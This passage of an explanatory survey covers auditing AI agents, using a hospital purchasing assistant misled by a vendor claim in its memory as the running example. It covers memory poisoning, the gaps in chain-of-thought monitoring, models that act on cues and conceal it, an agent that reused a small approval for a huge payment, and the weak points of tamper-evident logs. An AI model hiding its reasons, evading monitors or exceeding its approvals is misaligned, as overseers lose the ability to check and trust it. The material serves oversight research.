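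The failure can occur only if the server keeps a session's cache across the rollback. A cache that reuses calculations only for text in the new request is not affected. Customers of commercial services often can't see which kind of cache is in use. When they can't, Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness record that the cache is hidden and resend the prompt without server state.

### Logs without approvals or times

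Kekatos and colleagues also tested five general safety rules on recorded runs. A typical rule is that an agent may delete something only after an approval. They wrote the rules in a formal language for describing events over time and checked them with an existing monitoring program.

The rules flagged 71.8% of the attack sequences in STAC, a benchmark of multi-step attacks, and 70.1% of successful attacks in AgentDojo. They also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. Approvals were nearly always missing from the logs, so a rule against unapproved deletions flagged almost every deletion.

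| Collection | Runs or records with an explicit approval | Timestamps |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 0 of 6,899 | None |
| STAC | 6 of 483 | None |
| R-Judge | 2 of 571 | None |

Shah and Kathrotia cite this as evidence about agent traces, but all three collections come from benchmarks, not deployed products. In AgentDojo, the user sends only one message, at the start, so nobody could have approved anything, and a better log format wouldn't change that.

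A comparison with τ-bench supports this explanation. Agents in this benchmark of customer service tasks must ask before changing anything. Kekatos and colleagues found words giving permission before the change in 52.5% of 1,980 runs. The approvals were in the conversation text, and none of the benchmark's tools recorded them as separate events.

For the hospital, a policy such as "the purchasing office must confirm the vendor within 30 days before an order" requires a record of both the approval and its time. The assistant would also have to ask the office and give it a chance to respond, since adding an approval field to the log would achieve nothing otherwise.

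### The test with 240 runs

Shah and Kathrotia built a version of their recording system and tested it on 240 runs, half of them harmless and half with a planted fault. There were six kinds of fault, with 20 runs each:

- a hostile observation with a forged source
- a user constraint lost in compaction
- authority collapse when memories were merged
- reuse of an old approval after a rollback
- a rollback that left the server's cache in place
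- a sub-agent that exceeded its permissions or handled untrusted content

They compared their records with two simpler ones. One used OpenTelemetry's format for events in AI systems, and the other logged only tool calls.

| Record | Faulty runs detected | False alarms on harmless runs | Responsible step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry events | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
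| Transfer records, checks without a model | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The checks that don't use a model missed only constraints that compaction lost by paraphrasing them. These checks compare names and identifiers before and after compaction, so they can miss a paraphrase that keeps every name but loses the instruction.

The full system identified the right step in 118 of the 120 faulty runs. Shah and Kathrotia then removed one part of the record at a time. The system identified the right step in 58 runs without the links between input and output, 78 without the approvals and cache identifiers, and 100 without the comparison of text before and after a rewrite. The losses of 60, 40 and 18 add up to 118. This is consistent with each planted fault being traceable through only one part of the record: three kinds of fault through the links, two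 through the approvals and cache identifiers, and one through the comparison.

The result therefore shows that the system catches the faults its designers built it to catch, but not what share of failures in a working product it would explain. Shah and Kathrotia leave tests on live systems for future work. The 98.3% isn't comparable to the 14.2% on Who&When, because Who&When's failures arose naturally and its logs lack the transfer records. The comparison with OpenTelemetry depends on which fields a developer chooses to include, since an OpenTelemetry span could also contain the proposed fields.

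The measured overhead was small. Across 20,000 test calls, recording a transfer typically took 12 to 22 microseconds, except for compaction, which took 82. The average record was 524 bytes. These figures exclude the time for checks that call a model and the space for storing full texts. Records of screen images would need far more space, because the harness cannot fetch an old screen again.

In the purchase case, the hospital could use the records to trace the order back through the April prompt to the memory entry, then through the March write to the vendor's page. It would still need replays to find out whether the order depended on the entry.

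### Working from incomplete records

Many existing logs have no such links, and two projects try to recover some of the missing information. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds a dependency graph from an ordinary log after the run. It adds a link when a later tool call contains a file name, web address or identifier from an earlier output. It stores weaker matches, such as shared search terms, as candidates, and a language model can propose changes to the graph. It keeps exact links, candidates and the model's changes distinct, so a reader can discount the weaker ones.

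Wu and colleagues have marked 234 correct links by hand in ten traces but have not yet reported their method's accuracy. In the hospital's log, this method could connect the vendor's number in the order with the search result that contained it. Connecting the claim about regulated data to the order would be harder, because the claim has no identifier and could affect the order only by influencing the model's judgment.

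Nian and colleagues consider the case where the log is gone and only the final text remains. Each agent slightly alters its choice of words according to a secret key. An auditor who holds all the keys can later estimate which agent wrote each passage. In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent.

With the agents' names removed from Who&When logs, the three standard methods identified the responsible agent in at most 4% of cases. With names recovered from the hidden signal, they identified it in 22% to 24%, still well below the results with intact logs. The agents have to cooperate when they write the text, and heavy rewriting weakens the signal. The method also identifies only the author of a text, so in the hospital case it could confirm that the purchasing assistant wrote the sentence about patient files, but not that the sentence came from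 a vendor's website.

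## Whether stated reasoning records why an agent acted

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or call a tool. The model generates this text the same way it generates its final answer, so the text is not a measurement of the computation behind the order. Even if the trace contains a chain of thought, the hospital can't rely on it in place of replays or annotators to learn why the assistant chose the vendor. Wang and colleagues treat any link that rests on this text as declared, because a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on a memory entry it never mentions.

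In experiments from 2026, monitors that read a model's reasoning detected between about 5% and more than 90% of the influences that had changed its decision, depending heavily on the kind of influence. Operators often have less to read than these monitors did, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google return at most a summary of their hosted models' reasoning.

### A test for the operative reason

Suppose the hospital's purchasing policy is to prefer vendors with round-the-clock support. In April, the assistant cites the policy and writes that it chose this vendor for its round-the-clock support. Both the policy and the support are real. The assistant doesn't mention the stored claim about regulated data, although that claim caused it to choose the vendor.

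*Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be self-consistent, describes a test in which an investigator changes the factors that appear decisive in the model's stated reasoning and checks whether its behavior changes as that reasoning implies. To apply it, the hospital would delete the preference for support from the policy and replay the session. This tests only the stated reason, so the hospital should also replay the session without the stored claim.

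| Without the policy's preference | Without the stored claim | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Same vendor | Another vendor | The claim was decisive and the stated reason was not |
| Another vendor | Same vendor | The stated reason was decisive and the claim was not |
| Another vendor | Another vendor | The order depended on both, so the stated reason was true but incomplete |
| Same vendor | Same vendor | Either was enough by itself, or something else decided |

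Removing both would help distinguish the two possibilities in the last row. The model writes new reasoning in each replay, so the results show what it tends to do in this situation. They can establish only how likely it is that a given consideration influenced the original run.

### Hints that models used but didn't mention

In the classic experiment, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint. If the model's answer changes to match the hint, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) applied this design to reasoning models. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned about 25% of the hints it used and DeepSeek R1's mentioned 39%, but the rate was often below 20%.

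In these tests, the hint typically appears in the user's message, but agents receive much of their information from tools and memory. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the source makes a difference. They gave 15 open-weight models 5,000 prompts with a clue to someone's preferences, such as political leaning or level of expertise. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output. Some clues stated the preference outright, while others were raw emails, notes or browsing histories from which the model had to infer it.

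Two measurements matter here. The *cue-following rate* (CFR) is the share of answers that take the preferred side. The *verbalized commitment rate* (VCR) is the share of those answers whose reasoning records a decision to tailor the response. The share of all answers that follow the preference without such a record is then

unverbalized adoption = CFR · (1 − VCR)

If half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning records the decision in 60% of those, the rate of unverbalized adoption is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20.

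All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the clue came from a tool. The difference in VCR ranged from 0.08 to 0.77, and unverbalized adoption was 0.03 to 0.21 higher for tool output. This is a problem for the hospital because an agent such as OpenClaw reads its memory through a search tool, so the vendor's claim would arrive as tool output.

The absolute rates should be treated with some caution because each clue pointed to one of two sides, so an answer could match the preference by chance, in which case the reasoning left nothing out. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding cases where the model took a firm position without the clue, but they did not test whether the clue caused each answer. The comparison between user messages and tool output is more reliable because both used identical wording.

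Instructing models to attribute every relevant piece of information didn't reliably help. It narrowed the difference on seven models and widened it on four. For four of the seven, the difference narrowed mainly because the models left more decisions unrecorded when the clue came from the user. A team that monitored only the difference would have mistaken this for an improvement.

### How much a monitor catches

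Even complete reasoning helps only if someone notices what it contains. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) therefore treats *detection rate*, the share of cases that a monitor catches, as the measure that matters most.

Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, measured this rate on seven reasoning models. They gave each model a task, then repeated it with an irrelevant detail that favored another decision, such as a remark about an airline's labor practices. When the decision changed, a monitor built on GPT-5 read the reasoning and judged whether the detail had influenced the decision. The monitor was told which detail to look for, an advantage investigators usually lack.

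In a second version, the prompt instructed the model to act on the detail and hide that it had done so. In a third, the detail again appeared in passing, but the developer's instructions were to focus on relevant factors.

| Task | Detail in passing | Told to use and conceal it | In passing, with instructions to focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices, such as flights | 16% | 62% | 5% |
| Ratings of essays, job candidates, patients and creative writing | 57% | 68% | 25% |
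| Hard multiple-choice questions, after examples with a pattern in the answers | 5% on six models, 75% on the other | 60% | Not tested |
| Choosing a programming library | 93% | 94% | 57% |

The models' reasoning often repeated the instruction to conceal, which made those cases easier to catch. The stored vendor claim is more like a detail mentioned in passing, because nobody told the assistant to hide it.

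A careful team could easily make the mistake described in the last column. On everyday choices, telling the model to focus on practical factors such as price and timing cut detection from 16% to 5% but barely reduced how often the irrelevant detail changed the decision. If the hospital gave its assistant a similar instruction, the assistant might place the same orders and give more businesslike reasons for them.

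Detection rates also determine how much an investigator can infer when the reasoning contains no mention of something. Suppose an investigator starts with a 50% probability that the stored claim changed the order, and the monitor never raises a false alarm. If the detection rate is 93%, finding no mention of the claim lowers that probability to about 7%. If the rate is 16%, it falls only to about 46%.

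A monitor may also learn most of what it can from the agent's actions, without seeing its reasoning. In a separate test, Gema and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Luna to pick out answers that followed a preference. With the reasoning included, it scored 0.71 to 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Including the reasoning raised the score by 0.010 to 0.019 when the clue came from the user, and by no detectable amount when it came from a tool. The score of a weaker monitor, GPT-4o mini, rose by 0.020 to 0.027 in every condition.

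Operators also cannot assume that newer models will be easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### When the task needs written working

Reasoning is most informative when the model can't reach its decision without it. Long arithmetic is an example, because the model has to write down intermediate results to use them later. Duzan and Stickland cite an experiment by Emmons and colleagues (2025) in which cases of a model acting on an influence without mentioning it disappeared when doing so required several steps of arithmetic.

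The paper's own version replaced a single fact about an airline with a chain of facts about its parent company, contractors and so on, scattered through the prompt. The model had to connect them to learn which airline had the bad record. On everyday choices, detection rose from 12% to 51% for the details that could be rewritten this way. It rose from 6% to 76% for Claude Opus 4.5, but only from 31% to 33% for Grok 3 Mini. Most models needed written reasoning for chains of six links, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 needed it only at 15. If stronger models can do more without written reasoning, this gain in detection will probably shrink.

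To compare five-year costs across nine vendors for the hospital, the assistant would need to write out its steps, which would probably show which prices it used. But applying the stored claim takes only one step, so the assistant can do it without mentioning the claim.

An agent's stated decision is also a good guide to what it does next. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) studied poker-playing agents that had to write their decision on a labeled line before acting. On three models, the action contradicted that line in only 0.7% to 1.8% of cases. Some apparent unfaithfulness comes from misreading the agent's reasoning. A program that guessed the decision from phrases in the reasoning reported contradictions in 22% to 26% of cases on two of the models, mostly because it picked up options the agent had considered and rejected.

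However, a match between an agent's stated decision and its action doesn't show that the stated reasons produced the decision. In one poker hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 put its chance of winning at 42% when it needed 16.7%, and restated a rule under which it should raise. It then only called, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Such misapplied rules accounted for a third of that model's interpretable errors, and 99.5% of them erred toward caution. On DeepSeek-Reasoner, they accounted for 8%. This kind of mismatch is easy to find because the rule, the inputs and the decision are all in the text. The hospital's case has no such contradiction, since the vendor does offer the support that the policy prefers.

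### What operators receive

Most of these experiments used models whose full reasoning researchers could read. Developers who build on hosted models see less of the reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models* and Google's *Gemini thinking*, both as of June, and Anthropic's *Thinking*, as of November 2026. The exception in the table comes from OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, a guide for people who run its open-weight models.

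| Model | Full readable reasoning | Summary | Encrypted reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Never | On request for newer models, by default for older ones | Yes |
| OpenAI's hosted models | No | On request, for models that support it | On request, for developers who keep the history themselves |
| Gemini | No | Optional, and sometimes empty | Always |
| gpt-oss | Yes | Not needed | Not needed |

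On newer Claude models, the reasoning field is empty unless the developer asks for a summary. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna reports finding a 600-character signature in Claude Code's session logs where he expected the reasoning text. The signature is the encrypted reasoning, which the harness sends back so that the model can continue after a tool call. The hospital can archive the signature but can't read the reasoning in it.

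In Anthropic's system, a different model writes the summary of the assistant's reasoning. If the summary doesn't mention the stored claim, a reader can't tell whether the claim was missing from the reasoning or the second model left it out. The detection rates that Duzan and Stickland report for Claude models have the same ambiguity, because their monitor also received summaries.

The reasoning field sometimes contains short progress updates, which several Claude models write for the person watching the agent. When a developer requests summaries, these updates arrive in the same format as summarized reasoning, with nothing to distinguish them. An auditor could mistake a progress update for the assistant's reason for placing an order.

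Reasoning can also be lost from a session without an error. If the harness switches to a model that can't read the earlier encrypted blocks, Anthropic's service discards them and the new model continues without them. A useful trace would therefore record which model handled each call, the display setting, and whether the stored text is full reasoning, a summary or a progress update.

Encryption also affects replay. On the newest Claude models, the service can reject a request if the developer changes an earlier message but keeps the reasoning blocks after it. An investigator who removes the vendor's claim must therefore discard the later reasoning and rerun the model from the edited message. A fair test requires this anyway, because the old reasoning may already contain the claim.

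Full access to an agent's reasoning would give investigators better leads, especially for choosing which entries to remove in a replay, but reading the reasoning would still not be the same as observing what caused the action. Gema and colleagues tested 15 models, all open-weight, and the judges could read the models' reasoning, but it still omitted many decisions.

### Making the order depend on the stated reason

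A harness can sometimes make an agent act on its stated reason, instead of checking afterwards whether it did. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) found that models often bypassed intermediate results in their context when producing an answer. When the models had to pass those results to a tool as a structured argument, the problem nearly disappeared across eight models and four datasets. The models were small, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current products.

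The hospital could apply the same idea by making the order tool require an approval record number. Ordinary code would look up that number in the purchasing office's register and refuse the order if it found no match. The vendor's claim has no such record, so the April order would have failed whatever the assistant wrote about round-the-clock support. For orders that went through, the harness would log the approval number as an argument to the tool call. The hospital could enforce its rule this way even though it still wouldn't know why the assistant preferred one approved vendor to another.

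## Records protected against alteration

The approval number in the hospital's order log is good evidence only if nobody changed the log later. An administrator or an attacker who had taken over the server could edit an ordinary log. Standard cryptographic methods can expose such changes with little overhead, but they can't show that the log includes everything the assistant did or that its entries were true when written. The log's completeness and accuracy depend mainly on who writes it.

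### A chain of four entries

A *hash function* turns any text into a short fingerprint, called a hash. Changing one character changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different text with the same one. In a *hash chain*, each hash covers both the current entry and the previous hash:

*h*₁ = H(*e*₁), *h*₂ = H(*e*₂, *h*₁), *h*₃ = H(*e*₃, *h*₂), *h*₄ = H(*e*₄, *h*₃)

In the hospital's April session, *e*₁ could be the employee's request, *e*₂ the memory entry that the harness loaded, *e*₃ the order, and *e*₄ the assistant's closing message. The harness stores each hash beside its entry. An auditor recomputes the hashes and compares them with the stored ones.

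If someone changes *e*₂ to hide the vendor's claim, the recomputed *h*₂ no longer matches the recorded one, so anyone with the log can detect the change. If that person also replaces *h*₂, *h*₃ and *h*₄ with recomputed values, the altered log passes the check. The auditor can then detect the change only with a copy of the original *h*₄ from somewhere that person couldn't reach.

Deleting *e*₄ doesn't require recomputing any hashes, because the first three entries already form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), a proposal for screening agents that design genomes, therefore lets the verifier check the log against a final hash and an entry count kept elsewhere. If the harness never logs the order, the hash and count will match the incomplete log, so the auditor needs someone else's record of the order.

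| What happened | Detectable from the log alone? | With the final hash and entry count from outside? | With the log and the vendor's order records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone changed *e*₂ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone changed *e*₂ and recomputed the later hashes | No | Yes | No |
| Someone deleted *e*₄ | No | Yes | No |
| The harness never logged *e*₃ | No | No | Yes |

### Keys, trees and anchors

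A secret key can stop outsiders from recomputing the chain, for example through a *keyed hash*, which nobody can calculate without the key. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested five kinds of tampering on such a chain, 100 times each, and the verifier caught all 500 attempts. The tests did not include removing entries from the end of the chain or an attacker who had the key.

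Anyone who can check a keyed hash can also forge one. A *digital signature* avoids this by using a private key to sign and a public key to check. But the agent's operator usually holds the private key, and so can still rewrite the log and sign it again.

*Anchoring* addresses this by placing the latest hash where the operator can't change it, such as with another organization, a timestamping service, a public append-only log or a blockchain. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a second log under the operator's control isn't enough, because auditors would still have to trust the operator. Anchoring can also expose a *fork*, in which the operator keeps two valid versions of the history and shows them to different auditors. Entries written since the last anchor remain unprotected.

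To avoid publishing a hash for every entry, many designs combine entries in a *Merkle tree*. For four entries, the program hashes each one, hashes the results in pairs, and then hashes the two pair hashes to get the *root*. The operator needs to publish only the root. To prove that *e*₂ was in the log, the operator supplies *e*₂, the hash of *e*₁ and the pair hash for *e*₃ and *e*₄, and the auditor recomputes the root. The auditor doesn't see the other entries. With 100 entries, the proof takes seven hashes.

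### Unchanged, complete and true

*Auditable Agents* (2026) found protected records in only two of the approaches it surveyed. It ranks protection in four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. The scale measures only whether someone could change a record unnoticed, so even a signed record can still be incomplete or false.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that these protections can't show that a log is complete. The proof assumes that the operator may leave actions out of its log but doesn't invent any. Suppose the hospital truthfully claims that every order had an approval. In a second possible history, the assistant also placed an unapproved order that isn't in the log. The signed entries, the chain and the anchored hash are the same in both histories. Any rule that relies on them alone must therefore give the same verdict in both, so it can't safely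 confirm the claim.

Disproving the claim is easier. One order without an approval is enough, provided that the purchasing office's register is complete for the period.

Zhao illustrates the problem with an invented firm whose agent emails documents. The agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, but the firm's mail gateway recorded four. A person may have sent the fourth from the same account, so comparing the two records reveals the discrepancy but doesn't show whether the agent's log is missing an email.

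In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the coding agent aider and made aider write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it inserted a sentence the model had never written. The chain passed verification in all 28. Records can also be incomplete without bad intent. SWE-agent, another coding agent, rejects a reply that requests several tool calls at once, and it records neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar rejection affected 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5.

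These problems were much easier to find with a second, separately kept record. The researchers' test environment kept its own ledger of what passed between the harness and the model, and they checked the ledger and the harness's record against each other. On new records, this check found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. Without the ledger, the most reliable of the models reading the records found 49% of the alterations in an earlier set and wrongly flagged 5% of clean records.

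The ledger can show that the model wrote a sentence, but not that the sentence is true. It also has to be independent of the harness in practice, because a hospital administrator who controls both can change both.

### A recorder on the agent's side

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, keep the record on the agent's side and anchor it outside. Each event covers the proposed action, any policy check and human approval, what ran, what changed, and which sources and software the agent used. The recorder chains the events and builds a Merkle tree over each batch, for example 100 events. It then combines the tree's root *M*<sub>t</sub> with the previous batch's result:

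*R*<sub>t</sub> = H(*M*<sub>t</sub>, *R*<sub>t−1</sub>)

Only *R*<sub>t</sub> and a link to its predecessor go on a public blockchain. Anyone with a disclosed event and its proof can use this anchor to check that the event is unchanged, without trusting the operator.

The tests altered a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain alone caught edits and deletions at nine positions but missed those affecting the final event. Adding Merkle trees caught the tenth, and only anchoring caught forks. The nine-in-ten result assumes that the attacker leaves the later hashes unchanged. Someone who controls the machine could recompute the chain, along with any roots not yet published.

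Recording took about 48 microseconds per event, compared with 20 for plain logging. Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost an estimated $2.30 on a secondary Ethereum network and $6,885 on the main one. A batch closes after 100 events, so a purchasing assistant that produced one event a minute would leave its latest entries unanchored for up to 100 minutes, unless the recorder also closed batches by time.

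The design depends on the blockchain staying available. Someone must also keep the events themselves, because a root alone proves only that a log existed. The hospital may not need a blockchain, since Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. They recommend public anchoring when organizations in a dispute haven't agreed beforehand on a neutral party.

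Outside services don't have to cooperate, but an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry. The links between batches can expose a missing batch, but not an event that never reached the recorder. The design explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

### Receipts from the service that receives the action

The service at the other end of a tool call also knows what the agent asked it to do. In a protocol called Sello, which Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, describes, that service writes the record:

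1. The agent presents an authorization token that contains its owner's public encryption key. The token issuer has signed the token, so the agent can't substitute another key.
2. The service performs or refuses the action. It then writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output.
3. It encrypts the receipt for the owner, signs it with its own key and submits it to a public log built on a Merkle tree.
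4. The owner later searches the log for receipts linked to the token, checks the signatures and decrypts the contents.

The agent and its operator can't forge a receipt without a service's key. The protocol also assumes that the owner's private key is safe and that at least one service is honest. A thief who steals a service's key could backdate a forged receipt, so owners check whether the key was still valid when the log accepted the receipt.

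Creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28, excluding network time. Figuera analyzes possible attacks but doesn't report running any.

A service that doesn't take part issues no receipts, so the owner can't tell whether the agent did anything there. According to Figuera, adoption was zero in 2026 because services had no reason to issue receipts. Even if every service took part, the log could return only ten of twenty matching receipts. Each returned receipt comes with valid proof that it is in the log, but nothing proves that the set is complete. Querying several independent logs or downloading a whole log would reduce the risk of missing receipts.

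In the hospital's case, the vendor would sign the receipt for the April order. The receipt is good evidence against an assistant that denies placing the order, but weaker evidence against the vendor, which could sign a receipt for an order that never existed. If the vendor's site also issued receipts for page requests, the hospital could use the hashes to prove that its saved copy from the March session was the page the vendor had served.

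### A record before the action

An ordinary harness logs an order after placing it, so a crash between the two steps leaves the order unrecorded. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) instead writes the proposed action, the decision on it and any human approval to a signed hash chain on disk before releasing the action. An auditor with the log and a public key can later recalculate each decision from its recorded inputs.

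How strictly this rule is enforced depends on how the agent connects to its tools. With tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections, a proxy holds the call until the record is safely stored. With the Python library, the agent's own program is supposed to wait, and Janus can't stop a program that ignores a refusal. Both methods work without the receiving service taking part, but neither covers a tool the agent can reach another way.

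The median added delay was 5.4 milliseconds for one task at a time on an empty log and 13.5 milliseconds for eight simultaneous tasks on a fuller log. For 256 simultaneous tasks, it was 65.9 milliseconds, well over the target of 25. This delay would hardly matter for the hospital's orders.

Arslan stopped the controlling program at 144 points in one set of tests and 81 in another, and the tasks resumed with the correct outcome each time. A separate three-day test killed the log writer 81,033 times without damaging the log's integrity. The tampering tests initially missed a bundle of signed records with its end cut off, which is the same weakness that deleting *e*₄ exploits. The verifier now checks a signature over the list of segments.

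Another fault in an early version let an agent use a person's approval of a payment of 100 to make a payment of 1,000,000, because Janus tied the approval to the attempt instead of the payment. The audit checked entries one by one and found nothing wrong, since each recorded decision was consistent with its own inputs. Later reviews found five ways around the first fix, and Arslan has since closed all five.

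In a lending test on the Python route, a model approved six loans above the bank's limit. A plain agent paid all six, while Janus refused them. Arslan notes that the plain agent would also have refused them if it had contained the same three-line check. Janus added a record of each refusal and its inputs. But Janus checked only the amounts the agent declared. In a related run where every loan was approved, it paid 4,000 euros on an application labeled as a request for 40,000, because the model had extracted the lower figure.

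Auditors also have to trust the holder of the signing key, who could write a consistent false history because Janus has no outside anchoring. A tool or agent without its own key can make unsigned statements unless the operator requires signatures.

### Receipts that control memory writes

Like Proof-of-Execution Memory, *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) restricts what the agent may rely on by using a record that the agent can't write. It places a separate program, a proxy, between the agent and its tools. The proxy signs a receipt for every call and distinguishes four outcomes: success, failure by the tool, rejection before the tool ran, and a crash during the call. It keeps the signing key out of the tools' environment, so a compromised tool can't read the key there and forge receipts.

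The memory store accepts only entries with a valid signature from one of five permitted kinds of source, such as a user's explicit statement or a verified tool result. The permitted kinds don't include the model's own account of what it did or untrusted text from tools. A claim from the web can still enter as an inference after a check for independent sources.

In the tests, the verifier rejected all 200 altered receipts, and the store refused all 100 unauthorized writes and accepted all 200 authorized ones. Half of the unauthorized writes used forged keys and half were the model's unsupported statements. These results confirm that the code applies its rules, but they don't measure how often the rules lead to the right decision about a memory.

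The hospital's store would reject the vendor's claim as untrusted text unless the claim passed the check for independent sources. That check reliably merged copied web pages, but it merged only 40% of groups when about 30% of the wording was changed, and none when about 45% was changed. Several rewritten copies of the vendor's statement could therefore count as separate sources.

Maxwell reports a median overhead of 17.9 milliseconds for the component that compares the agent's final message with the receipts, but gives no overhead for the receipts themselves. On 60 live runs, that component caught 25 of 26 false claims of success but also flagged 13 of 34 correct messages.

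The guarantees depend on a secure operating system and proxy, and on the agent having no direct shell or web access, which would bypass the proxy. The tool servers don't need to change, but if one falsely reports success, the receipt will be false but validly signed.

The table compares the four designs when their trust assumptions hold.

| Design | Unchanged | Complete | True |
|---|---|---|---|
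| Agent Flight Recorder | Yes, up to the last anchor | No, though a missing batch is detectable | Not checked |
| Notarized Agents | Yes, once the receipt is in the log | Only if every service takes part and the logs return every receipt | Depends on the service's honesty |
| Janus | Yes, against anyone without the signing key | For effects that pass through the MCP proxy | Depends on the facts the agent declares |
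| Epistemic Guard | Yes for the entries that remain, against anyone without the signing key | For calls that pass through the proxy | Depends on what the tool reports |

### Deleting data from a protected record

The hospital may have to keep its logs but delete a patient's details from them. Simply deleting an entry breaks the chain, and a blockchain may retain its data indefinitely. Most proposals therefore keep sensitive text out of the protected structure.

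For each event, *Agent Flight Recorder* adds a small record to a hash chain. The record contains the event's position, a few details such as the time and tool name, and a hash of the full contents. The system encrypts the contents and stores them separately. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a similar system for authorizing agents' actions, deletes old encrypted contents but keeps their rows and adds an entry recording the deletion. The chain remains valid because its hashes never covered the encrypted text.

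Destroying the decryption key can have the same effect as deleting the contents, but this is hard to do for a single event in *Agent Flight Recorder*. The program derives each event's key from a batch key, and each batch key from a master secret, so it can derive a deleted key again. To erase one patient's event this way, the hospital would have to replace the master secret and re-encrypt everything else.

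A plain hash can also reveal deleted text. If everything in an entry is predictable except which of 5,000 patients it names, anyone with the hash can try all 5,000 names and see which one matches. A keyed hash limits this guessing to people who have the key, and destroying the key later prevents it entirely. Until then, an auditor also needs the key to check the contents against the hash.

The remaining details may still be sensitive. Sello's public log shows which service signed each receipt, and anyone with the agent's token can find all the receipts linked to it. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that destroying keys satisfies Europe's data protection law, because that depends partly on whether the remaining details can identify someone. A second writer creates another copy of the data to protect, so Zhao recommends that it keep only the fields needed to check the claim.

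Deletion also limits later investigations. If the hospital erased the contents of the April session, the chain could still show that an order was placed and that nobody had changed the remaining record. But the hospital could no longer replay the session with the vendor's claim removed.

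## What deployed products, standards and laws record

To replay the April session, the hospital would need the text of the prompt, the memory entry and the tool outputs. By default, the main shared format for agent records leaves that text out, and Claude Code hides prompt text. The remaining names, times and token counts help an engineer find a slow or failed call, but they don't show why the assistant chose a vendor. Fields for memory writes are newer and less settled. The logging articles of Europe's AI law don't mention memory.

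### The fields in OpenTelemetry

OpenTelemetry publishes *semantic conventions*, which are agreed names for the fields on a span, so that different monitoring tools can read the same records. The table draws on two OpenTelemetry documents, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*.

| Event | Expected where available | Only if someone turns it on |
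|---|---|---|
| Agent invocation | Agent's name, identifier and version; conversation identifier | Messages to and from the model |
| Model call | Provider, model requested and model used, token counts, reason for stopping | System instructions, messages, tool definitions |
| Tool call | Tool's name and type, call identifier, any error | Arguments and result |
| Retrieval | Identifier of the data source | Query; identifiers and scores of the documents found |

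Under these defaults, the span for the April order would contain the ordering tool's name, an identifier for the call, and the start and end times. It would omit the vendor and the price because they are arguments. The span would exist only if the harness or the hospital's developers had instrumented the tool, because the application often runs tools itself and automatic instrumentation may not cover them.

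Almost every field has the status "Development", so its name can still change. The exceptions in the table's source documents are the error type and the server's address and port. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* directs readers to a separate repository for the generative AI conventions. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article from the software vendor TrueFoundry, dates the move to June 2026 and reports that the new repository had no official release as of August 21.

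Older field names will stay in use for some time, because programs that follow version 1.36.0 or earlier are supposed to keep emitting them unless the operator opts in to the newer ones. Two programs at the hospital could therefore record the same kind of event under different names, and an investigator would have to search for both.

### Why the text is missing

OpenTelemetry gives practical reasons for leaving content out of traces. Prompts and outputs are large, often sensitive and sometimes subject to privacy rules, and the engineers who watch for slow calls may not be allowed to read them. OpenTelemetry lets developers record no content, record it on the spans, or store it elsewhere and put a reference there.

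The document recommends the last choice for production systems with large or sensitive content, and that choice would suit the hospital. Purchasing staff could see that an order happened, but only an investigator could open the text behind it. However, the document still has a "TODO" where it should explain how to record the references, so each team has to invent its own method, which an outside investigator then has to learn.

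Even when content recording is turned on, the record may be incomplete. A program may offer to shorten individual messages, which could remove the one sentence on the vendor's page about regulated data. Monitoring systems also commonly keep only a sample of their traces. If a developer has attached code that uploads content to outside storage, that code should run whether or not the system keeps the span, so the hospital could have a saved prompt without the span that shows which run it belongs to.

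AAIF, an industry foundation for open agent software, recommends storing metadata first and capturing full text only for sampled runs, failures or debugging. This is sensible for faults that show up immediately. But the hospital's order raised no error, so a rule that saves text only after a failure would have saved no text. Turning on recording after someone found the mistake would have been too late.

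A better compromise may be what AAIF calls a "context receipt", a short record of what entered the prompt, without the text itself. It includes the versions of the prompt and tool list, the identifiers and versions of retrieved documents, their ranks, and which of them the harness passed to the model. If the harness treated memory entries as retrieved documents, the receipt for April would identify the vendor entry. The hospital could recover the entry's wording if the memory store kept old versions, but it would still need a copy of the vendor's page saved in March.

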